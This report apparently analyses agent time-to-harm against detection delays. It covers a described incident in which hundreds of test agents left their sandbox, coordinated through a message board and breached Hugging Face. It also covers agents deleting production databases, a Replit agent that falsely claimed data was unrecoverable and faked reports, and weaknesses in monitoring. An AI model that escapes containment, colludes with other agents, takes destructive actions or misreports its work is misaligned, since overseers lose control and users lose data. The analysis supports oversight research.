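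For Hugging Face, on the other hand, containment came almost six days before OpenAI's alert, because Hugging Face cut the agents off itself.

### How Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The security team had already cut network access when the last agent action occurred at 14:14 on Monday, so detection came before then. If "earlier this week" means Monday at the earliest, Hugging Face detected the breach between 43 and 58 hours after the first disclosure of its data. The upper limit is more certain, because the lower one depends on which day the company's week starts.

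Measured from the same disclosure, OpenAI took 8.3 days to get its alert and about nine or ten days to connect its agents with the breach. Hugging Face was therefore at least three and a half times as fast as OpenAI.

This is the reverse of what one might expect, because OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. But Hugging Face had software watching its production systems for intruders, and a language model sorted through the resulting warnings and connected enough of them to flag the compromise. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research runs like these. Its logs were excellent for reconstructing the breach afterwards.

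Hugging Face also counts as late for the late-detection share, because the agents had credentials within minutes of their first success and kept going for two days. The record needs a separate delay for each organisation. A forecast of how fast operators notice their own agents' errors should use OpenAI's delay, because using Hugging Face's would make operators look much more alert than OpenAI was.

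OpenAI worked out its involvement partly through contact with Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. It contacted Hugging Face again on the 20th about credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence. Without the unrelated attack of 19 July, they might have traced the breach to OpenAI before OpenAI did.

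### Why the signals did not lead to detection

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff came closest to identifying the problem before the breach. They traced the port sweeps to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. This was a correct and fairly complete account of what would go wrong two weeks later.

OpenAI hasn't explained in detail why its on-call staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert that looks like an attack can be explained as part of the test. Tracing the alert to the test showed who was sweeping the ports, but not whether the agents were still doing what the test allowed. Companies that run security tests will often face this problem, which is one reason to be careful about expecting a similar delay with an office assistant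 or a coding agent.

When responders opened a security incident on 5 July, this knowledge had not reached the leaders in charge of detection and response, who did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders treated the event as a compromised server. They removed shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to the server's developer. These repairs were sensible, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

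The problem at Hugging Face was the volume of events. Several security systems produced warnings during the attack, noze reports, but the company's processes did not combine them or raise their priority. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early probing as a series of low-confidence events, each below the level at which anyone would have escalated it. Most of the agents' actions also failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account. Each failed attempt was weak evidence of a break-in, and anyone looking for the successful ones had to search through thousands of failures across several systems while new attempts kept arriving.

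The agents spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend (11 July was a Saturday), which probably made things worse. Afterwards the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the previous alerting did not reliably do this.

OpenAI's three alerts also came at weekends. The port sweeps were on a Saturday, the package-server alert was on the Sunday of the US Independence Day weekend, and the July 19 alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday, San Francisco time. OpenAI does not blame the timing for any of its decisions, and three dates are too few to show a pattern. But unlike agents, people don't work at the same pace all week, so a coder should record the local time and weekday of each signal wherever a source gives them.

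### Would newer monitoring have caught it?

Since the breach, OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to research runs. The monitoring software examines agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

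If the breach began with the disclosure at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived by 04:38 on 10 July, 52.5 hours after the agents regained internet access. If staff had recognised the problem immediately, the detection delay would have fallen from about 12 days to at most about two, and OpenAI would have had a day to protect Hugging Face. Even if the claim is true, the page might have come after the break-in at the Modal customer's sandbox on 9 July.

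This claim is counterfactual, and nobody outside OpenAI has tested it. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so their investigation is not evidence for or against it. OpenAI also knew by then what to look for. It says that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in old transcripts, and a monitor designed after an incident should do well on that incident. Detecting the next unfamiliar incident would be a harder test. The monitor's usefulness would also depend on how many false alarms staff had to deal with, and OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate.

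A page would also have needed a better response than the 27 June alert got. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which should help. Whether this rule would have changed the June decision depends on whether "it's only the evaluation" would have counted as proof of a false alarm. The two-day figure belongs in an optimistic forecasting scenario and should not be entered in the dataset as an observed delay.

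### Counting actions when hundreds of agents act at once

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 agent actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The total comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, and matches the sum of the daily counts in noze's summary.

| Date | Recovered actions | Hours covered | Actions per hour |
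|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21.5 | 176 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24.0 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 24.0 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 24.0 | 162 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |
| Total | 17,613 | 107.8 | 163 |

The overall rate was 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, the rate was one every 11 seconds.

These figures combine the actions of many agents, although Hugging Face's account usually refers to "the agent" in the singular. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Spread evenly over 700 agents, the recovered actions come to 25 each in four and a half days, or about one every four hours. This average doesn't show how fast any one agent worked, because agents started and finished at different times and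 some did far more than others.

The count of recorded actions is also incomplete. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions by matching logs on the outside sandbox with records from its own platform. Over roughly the same days, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the board, about four times the number of recovered actions. Many of those had nothing to do with Hugging Face, but they show how much activity a victim's count can miss. Wijk and colleagues' figures are approximate too, because the team relied heavily on AI agents to sort the transcripts and a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

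What the hourly rate measures is the combined output of a group:

actions per hour = agents active × actions per agent per hour

The rate can therefore rise without any agent getting faster. New batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July. Wijk and colleagues also counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. More agents and a common target could account for much of the sevenfold increase between the two days, but the recovered data can't separate this from a change in the agents' individual pace.

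Running agents in parallel also shortens the time to harm, because the first success by any of them is enough. Suppose that each agent works independently and has the same small chance of finding a way in during every hour. The average wait for the first success is then:

average time to first success = average time for one agent ÷ number of agents

If one agent would need 1,000 hours on average to find a way in, 700 agents searching independently at the same time would need about 1.4 hours. This calculation doesn't describe what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents were not independent and most were not looking for a way in at the start. One agent found the first opening, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then dropped their other projects to join in.

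Sharing seems to have mattered most after that point. The first command ran on a Hugging Face worker 11 and a half hours after the first disclosure of data. By Hugging Face's clock, the agents had administrator access across several internal clusters, or groups of linked machines, 6 hours and 36 minutes later. The break-in took three days to begin but became severe less than a day later, so a detection system that needed a day to connect its warnings would have missed most of the period when the agents were easy to stop.

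Parallel agents are also harder to stop, because when one run ends, the others keep working and its messages stay on the board. Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why. Even so, Hugging Face recovered almost 3,900 actions from that day.

Public records almost never show how many agents were launched, but a rough figure exists for this incident. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 agents that joined the attack were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total. Most of them joined after finding others already at work, so these were not 700 separate accidents. A forecaster who multiplied next year's runs by that percentage and counted each expected case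 as an incident would predict hundreds of small incidents, whereas OpenAI had one very large one.

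## How quickly agents do damage

People use "speed" to mean at least four things when they talk about agents. Time per action is how long an agent spends on one command or message. Actions per hour is the combined output of all agents running at once, such as the 163 an hour that Hugging Face recovered from its July breach. Run length is how long an agent works before a person steps in. The fourth is time to harm.

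Only time to harm can be compared directly with the detection delay, because both are measured from the onset of the same incident. An agent that acts every 13 seconds takes about 270 actions in an hour. If a company needs an hour to notice problems, that count doesn't show whether damage will come before detection, because the agent might do damage with its first action, its two-hundredth or none of them.

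The number of actions an agent takes can be a poor measure of how much it changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, about one every 13 seconds, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

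The other three quantities still matter because they feed into the gap in different ways. Time per action helps determine the time to harm:

time to harm = actions from onset to harm × time per action + time for the damage to take effect

The number of actions an agent takes per hour affects how often incidents begin. Run length mostly affects how long they take to detect, because a person who checks only when the agent stops can't notice an incident any earlier.

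### Deletions that took seconds or minutes

The nine seconds in the PocketOS incident cover only the deletion. According to Crane, the agent had already hit a credential mismatch in the company's test environment, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. If the incident began with that search, the time to harm was longer than nine seconds, but nobody has published how much longer.

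The "30-hour outage" in the OECD's summary is less reliable. When Crane wrote his account, more than 30 hours had passed and the hosting provider still could not say whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their records. The 30 hours therefore measure his wait for an answer, and the length of the outage is unknown.

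A deletion two months earlier has a more detailed timeline. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a file listing what already exists, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026 it began creating duplicates of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources being created, stopped the agent and told it to remove the duplicates.

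He then copied the old files across, and the agent unpacked them without his noticing. Terraform's list now described the live platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The agent said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner, and Grigorev let it go ahead because the plan sounded logical. By about 11 p.m., the command had deleted the platform's servers, its database of two and a half years of coursework and the automated backups. Grigorev found out when he checked the site and it was down.

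The time to harm was at most about an hour, and Grigorev seems to have noticed the deletion within minutes. He still detected the incident late. He was watching the agent's output and had already stopped it once that evening, but he approved of the destructive command because he didn't know what it would destroy.

The Replit deletion of July 2025 has first-hand accounts but no usable clock times. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, appears to have found the loss when he returned for a new session, judging by a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent then told him, falsely, that it couldn't restore the database. That claim came too late to affect detection, but it could have made the damage permanent if Lemkin had believed it and given up.

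In all three cases, the agent did the damage while trying to fix something. PocketOS's agent was dealing with the credential mismatch, and Grigorev's was clearing up duplicates. Replit's agent, by SaaStr's account, ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Halamish and Tokarev describe a fourth case, in which an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt part of a live environment during troubleshooting, causing an outage of about 13 hours. These cases suggest that an agent is more dangerous just after something has gone wrong, though four well-publicised cases can't establish a rate.

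All three databases were also recovered, which shows how much the time to harm depends on the system an agent acts on. When PocketOS's agent sent its command, the hosting provider's software carried out such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. Abdelwahab reports that the provider now holds every deletion for 48 hours. The same command sent today would take two days to destroy the data permanently, although the customer's service might still go down immediately.

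### Errors that build up slowly

Some errors become serious only when an agent repeats them. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that a drinks maker's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. It also reports an IBM vice president's account of a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. Both stories are second-hand and neither includes a date or a detection time, so they are evidence that such errors happen but can't be used to measure how quickly they do damage or are detected.

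No single refund in a case like this is serious, so the time to harm depends on how large a loss the analyst decides to count:

time to serious harm = loss that counts as serious ÷ loss per hour

Suppose an agent working around the clock wrongly approves four $50 refunds an hour. It loses $1,000 in five hours and $10,000 in 50. If the company checks its accounts once a week, and the error is equally likely to start at any time between checks, about 70% of such errors will lose more than $10,000 before anyone notices, and 97% will lose more than $1,000. With daily checks, none will reach $10,000, but 79% will still lose more than $1,000. A forecaster therefore also has to choose the loss threshold in advance.

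Checking more often helps with slow errors, though it couldn't have helped PocketOS. But people may not know what to check. Before the Replit deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent all day hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. Anyone relying on those reports would have seen nothing wrong. Lemkin later found that the agent had filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people.

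Public records probably contain too few silent errors. Halamish and Tokarev count 23 incidents of what they call "hidden integrity failure" (their chart has 29), compared with 65 deletions, and they say that damage which leaves no trace is almost certainly undercounted. A wrong record can go unnoticed for months, unlike a missing database that takes a website down. Times to harm in a public dataset will therefore look shorter than those of agent errors in general. The five-day fault in Wu's personal assistant is one of the few silent errors with a published duration.

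| Incident | Onset | Time to harm | How people noticed | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 24 April 2026, afternoon | 9 seconds from the deletion command | Not stated; founder told the provider within 10 minutes | Yes, more than 30 hours later |
| DataTalks.Club | 26 February 2026, 10–11 p.m. | At most about an hour | Owner found the site down | Yes, after 24 hours |
| Replit | About 18 July 2025 | Unknown | User apparently returned to find the data gone | Yes, by 19 July |
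| Windows drive wiped by a coding agent | Not stated | At most about 40 minutes | Probably on the user's return | Unknown |
| Refunds against policy | Not stated | Gradual | Not stated | Unknown |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems were making errors faster than people could stop them well before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. According to the order against the firm by its regulator, the SEC (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

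Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed that something was wrong almost immediately after the market opened, when they saw a large position building up in one account.

The losses continued after staff noticed the problem. Nobody could tell where the position was coming from, and there was no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

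The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At an even pace, the unwanted trades would have passed the account's $2 million position limit in under a second. Only an automatic stop could have acted in time, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

Knight is an extreme case, because few systems can spend money as fast as a stockbroker's, and most agents take far fewer than 1,500 actions a second. The human response time is more applicable to other cases. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop a fault whose effects they could see from the start.

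### How long agents run unattended

The best public data on run length come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which divides Claude Code use into turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

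The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models. The later fall may have come from new users, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February.

The median turn lasts about five times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Limiting agents to short runs would therefore do little about the fastest errors, but it would give people more chances to catch slow ones.

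People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they are actively monitoring the agent instead of approving each step.

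Approving an agent's actions in advance and interrupting it while it works protect against different errors. Approval can stop a deletion before it starts, if the person understands the command. Interruption works only when the harm takes longer than a person needs to read the screen and react. Experienced users may be getting better at catching slow errors but losing some protection against fast ones.

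Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on data from companies using Claude Code in spring 2026, gives a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Jellyfish Research counts idle time, so the 94-minute figure doesn't mean that the longest runs had doubled since January. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated software process to finish. The supervision figures are more useful here because they show that people watch the longest turns least, and those turns give an error the most time to develop. People were active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile.

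Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. It used Claude to classify them, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 100 actions an hour, an agent with that mix would take an irreversible action every 75 minutes on average. Users presumably wanted nearly all of those actions. The sample includes an unknown number of simulated actions, and Anthropic couldn't see any later reviews in its customers' systems.

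### One error in 100,000 actions

Suppose, as an invented rate, that every action has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being a serious error, whatever came before it. If all serious errors were irreversible actions, and Anthropic's figure of 0.8% irreversible actions applied, one irreversible action in 800 would be a serious error.

The average wait for the next error is then:

average wait = 100,000 ÷ actions per hour

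Suppose also that harm comes five actions after the error and that the company takes an hour to detect each incident. An agent taking 100 actions an hour takes one every 36 seconds, so the time to harm is three minutes.

| | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average wait for the next serious error | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |
| Chance of at least one in an eight-hour day | 0.8% | 99.97% |
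| Time to harm within an incident | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Average number of undetected incidents at any moment | 0.001 | 1 |

Running 1,000 agents shortens the wait for the next incident from about six weeks to an hour, but each incident still takes three minutes to do harm. The detection delay is also unchanged, so both companies detect the same share of incidents late. The wait is measured from an arbitrary moment before anything has gone wrong, so comparing it with the one-hour detection delay doesn't show whether incidents are detected in time.

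The last row is the number of incidents per hour multiplied by the average detection delay in hours. The company with 1,000 agents has, on average, one undetected incident in progress. If its staff can investigate only one problem at a time and each takes more than an hour, they will fall behind, and the detection delay may also grow.

A rough comparison with real usage suggests either that 1 in 100,000 is too high or that very few people report serious errors. A later study by Anthropic covers about 235,000 people who used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026, and puts average use at 20 hours a week. If each of them ran one agent for 20 hours a week at 100 actions an hour, the invented rate would produce 4,700 serious errors every week. Halamish and Tokarev found 188 cases of damage without an attacker in almost three years of public records. Hours of use aren't the same as hours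 in which the agent is acting, but this can't account for such a large difference.

### When one error leads to another

The example assumes that errors are independent, but the evidence is against this. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They used Claude to find the earliest mistake that led to each failure and when the failure became visible. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 45-minute run with evenly spaced steps, the mistake would come after about eight minutes and the failure would become visible about 30 minutes later.

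In 72% of the runs, the agents saw or wrote something that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. These signals did not lead to detection, much like the alerts that OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face breach.

The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes and recover. Most of the tasks were research questions, and a typical run took between 9 and 33 steps. An agent managing a company's servers may behave differently. Still, the study and the deletions that happened during repairs give good reason to doubt that an agent is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, whatever happened before. Abdelwahab similarly observes that agents on his company's platform tend to keep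 going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse.

Suppose each incident consists of ten bad actions, an initial mistake and nine that follow from it, and the overall rate of bad actions is still 1 in 100,000. A new incident then begins once in every million actions, so the company with 1,000 agents has one every ten hours instead of every hour. Counting each bad action as a separate incident would overstate the number of incidents by a factor of ten.

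Errors can also be linked across agents, because the agents may share a model, instructions or a faulty tool. In that case, running agents in parallel does shorten the time to harm. At Hugging Face the link was a common target, and at Knight Capital it was the same old code on eight servers. If ten refund agents follow the same faulty instruction, they lose a total of $2,000 an hour, compared with $200 for one agent, and reach $10,000 in five hours instead of 50. Daily checks would catch a single agent before it lost $10,000, but would catch the group too late almost 80% of the time.

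## How long organisations take to notice

How much a faulty refund agent costs depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. Security teams have published detection times for years, and the latest editions of two well-known annual reports give figures of 14 days and 183 days. Both figures describe break-ins, and they differ by a factor of 13 partly because one is a median and the other a mean. Neither is a good estimate for agents' errors in general, because organisations notice many of those within minutes and may never notice some.

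### Averages and starting points

Mean time to detect (MTTD) is a simple average:

MTTD = sum of detection delays ÷ number of detected incidents

Suppose a company detects nine incidents after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 14 hours. Its MTTD is five hours and its median is four. It then discovers a tenth incident that has been going on for 100 days. The mean rises to 244.5 hours, or just over ten days, while the median rises only to 4.5 hours.

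The median detection time better describes a typical incident, but the number of undetected incidents at any moment depends on the mean. One error that goes undetected for 100 days counts as much towards that number as 600 errors that each go undetected for four hours.

Mean time to detect (MTTD) can also rise when a company improves its detection. If the company found the tenth incident because it had started searching its old logs, that improvement raised its MTTD almost fiftyfold for the month. Incidents that nobody has found yet are missing from both averages, a problem called right truncation.

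Published figures also measure detection time from different starting points. Suppose an intruder enters a network on 1 March and leaves the first trace in a log on 4 March. An alert goes off at noon on 11 March, and an analyst recognises the break-in two hours later. Detection took about ten days measured from the break-in, about seven days from the log entry, and two hours from the alert. A team could report any of these as its time to detect, but only the first measures the delay from onset.

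Investigators often can't establish when an intrusion began. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door that intruders install on network equipment, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they look, the record of how the intruder got in is gone. An investigator may then have to date the break-in from the oldest surviving trace, which makes the longest intrusions look shorter than they were.

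### Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found a median dwell time of 14 days in the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, investigates break-ins for clients, so the sample excludes break-ins that companies dealt with by themselves.

The median combines very different kinds of case. Espionage had a median dwell time of 122 days, and so did cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and the attackers told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases.

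Organisations discovered the first evidence themselves in 52% of all Mandiant's cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases and the attackers did in 14%. Discovery by the victim seems to be faster. A summary of the figures on longform.social gives a median of nine days for cases found internally and 25 for those reported by outsiders.

SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to ten in 2023. Some of that fall may have come from gangs announcing themselves after a few days, which ends the dwell time, rather than from better detection. Mandiant thinks the recent rise in the median probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so it doesn't necessarily mean that detection got worse. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell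 from 55% to 41%. Extending the fall or the recent rise would mean forecasting what kinds of attackers there will be.

Mandiant also reports how quickly criminal groups that specialise in breaking into networks hand over to a second group, which might install ransomware. The median time from break-in to handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The second group can then attack whenever it likes, so the 22-second figure measures how soon it gets access, not how soon it does damage.

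The ratio of 14 days to 22 seconds, about 55,000, is meaningless because the two medians come from different sets of cases and neither measures time to harm. The faster handoff does show that a security team can no longer count on having several hours to deal with an apparently minor infection before a more dangerous group arrives.

IBM (2026) uses a different kind of sample. It sponsors and analyses an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which this year covered 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, excluding very small and very large breaches. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the mean time to identify a breach at 183 days and the mean time to contain it at another 64. The total of 247 days was a few days longer than the year before.

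The study relies on interviews, whereas Mandiant's investigators examine the evidence. That difference and the choice of organisations could each explain some of the gap between 183 days and 14. But the difference between a mean and a median could alone produce a gap this large. In the ten invented incidents above, the mean was 54 times the median.

### Which figures apply to agents

Dwell times, which measure how long intruders go undetected, are far too long to use as estimates of how quickly organisations notice obvious agent errors. Intruders try to hide, and Mandiant's investigators found that some had cleared system logs and disguised changes to files. But when an agent deletes a live database, the website usually goes down. The founder of PocketOS had reported the deletion of its database within ten minutes, and a dwell time of 14 days is about 2,000 times as long.

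Other agent errors resemble the intrusions that are hardest to detect. An agent logs in with a real account and uses permissions that its owner gave it. If it overwrites the wrong customer's record, security software that looks for malware or stolen passwords will find neither. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that the accounts agents use often have high privileges and can be difficult to monitor. It reports that fewer than half of the organisations studied were actively securing such non-human accounts.

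The closest human comparison to an AI agent is probably the North Korean IT workers. Their employers hired them and gave them accounts, and much of what they do looks like ordinary work. The comparison is imperfect because these workers conceal who they are, while a company can usually read its agent's transcript.

Some errors give people no reason to investigate. The failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied included 58 from a system in which a coordinating agent directed several others. In 26 of these, the model supplier's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user who saw only the answer could easily have thought the job was finished.

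A silent error might go unnoticed even longer than a typical intrusion. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider or from the attacker. Customers may complain about a wrong bill, but nobody outside the company is likely to report a wrong figure in an internal forecast, and no attacker will reveal the error by demanding a ransom.

| Published figure | What it measures | Use for agent accidents |
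|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Mandiant) | Median time from break-in to detection | Rough middle value for silent errors |
| 122 days (Mandiant) | The same, for espionage and for North Korean IT workers | Pessimistic value for silent errors |
| 393 days (Mandiant) | Average dwell time with one hidden back door | None |
| 22 seconds (Mandiant) | Median time from break-in to handoff | None |
| 183 days (IBM) | Mean time to identify a breach | None as a typical delay |
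| 247 days (IBM) | Mean time to identify and contain a breach | None |

For obvious errors, a forecaster should use incident records instead of these figures. Those records suggest delays of minutes to about an hour. For silent errors, a range of five to 122 days is defensible. The lower end comes from the fault in Wu's personal assistant, and the upper end is Mandiant's median for its stealthiest groups. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 11.5 days after its agents had regained internet access, and OpenAI connected the agents with the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. That delay is close to the middle value of 14 days, but a single case can't confirm that value. Because the range is an assumption taken from a different problem, a forecast should give results for both ends.

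### Software that checks agents

Monitoring designed for agents can be much faster. *AIR* describes a system that checks for an incident after each completed step, using rules written in ordinary language. Under one rule, whenever the agent runs Python code, the system checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain and abandons its task.

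The researchers tested it on three kinds of agent, with these average times in seconds:

| Agent | Agent's own running time | Check | Response | Check and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Handles household objects | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
| Uses a web browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 37.7 |

A total of 17 to 38 seconds is very fast for security operations, but the check starts only after the step has finished. The coding agent deleted sensitive files in eight tests, and the system detected all eight deletions but could not reverse any. For 18 of the 25 kinds of incident in the coding tests, the researchers recorded no repair because the damage was irreversible.

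The system can prevent a repeat of an incident, but it would not restore a database that had already been deleted. After an incident, it writes a new rule that checks the agent's plans before the agent acts. Writing the rule took between 36 and 94 seconds on average, and the system produced a working rule after all eight deletions.

Detection rates were above 90% for all three kinds of agent. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' own lists of risks, and a company can't write a rule for an error it hasn't thought of. When a language model wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent, but stayed at 96% for household tasks.

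The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. This is encouraging, but a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would get 350 false alarms daily. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. *AIR* suggests running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent to reduce the delay.

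OpenAI's targets after the Hugging Face breach are slower, but they involve people. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI then allows a separate 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. It is also working on a way to shut down tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

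The first clock starts when the monitor raises its concern, which may be long after the agent's first bad action:

longest time from onset to pause = time until the monitor reacts + 30 minutes + 30 minutes

If the alert at 12:03 on 19 July counts as the monitor's reaction, these targets would have required a pause by about 13:03, four and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. That would be a large improvement for that kind of incident, but an hour is still far too long when an agent can delete a database in seconds.

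An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, according to IT Brief Australia. If an agent made a mistake in the first minute of a three-hour run, the review could come almost three and a half hours later. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. OpenAI hoped that a faster version could eventually check actions before agents took them.

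OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the reviews run separately from the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

Partnership on AI proposes three criteria for deciding how much real-time monitoring an agent needs. The first is what is at stake, such as whether the agent can see financial data or change critical code. The second is whether its actions can be undone. The third is how much freedom its design allows, such as whether it chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions. An agent that writes a user's online profile would need little monitoring, while one that pays invoices would need a lot.

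These criteria are sensible for setting priorities, but they don't cover how fast the monitoring has to be. Partnership on AI counts work in a sandbox or test environment as reversible, but that holds only as long as the agent stays inside. OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox when the July incident began.

### How well people spot agents' mistakes

An alert or transcript is useful only if the person reading it recognises the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three small studies. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks and answer questions.

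In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often (six times), the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. Several participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did badly.

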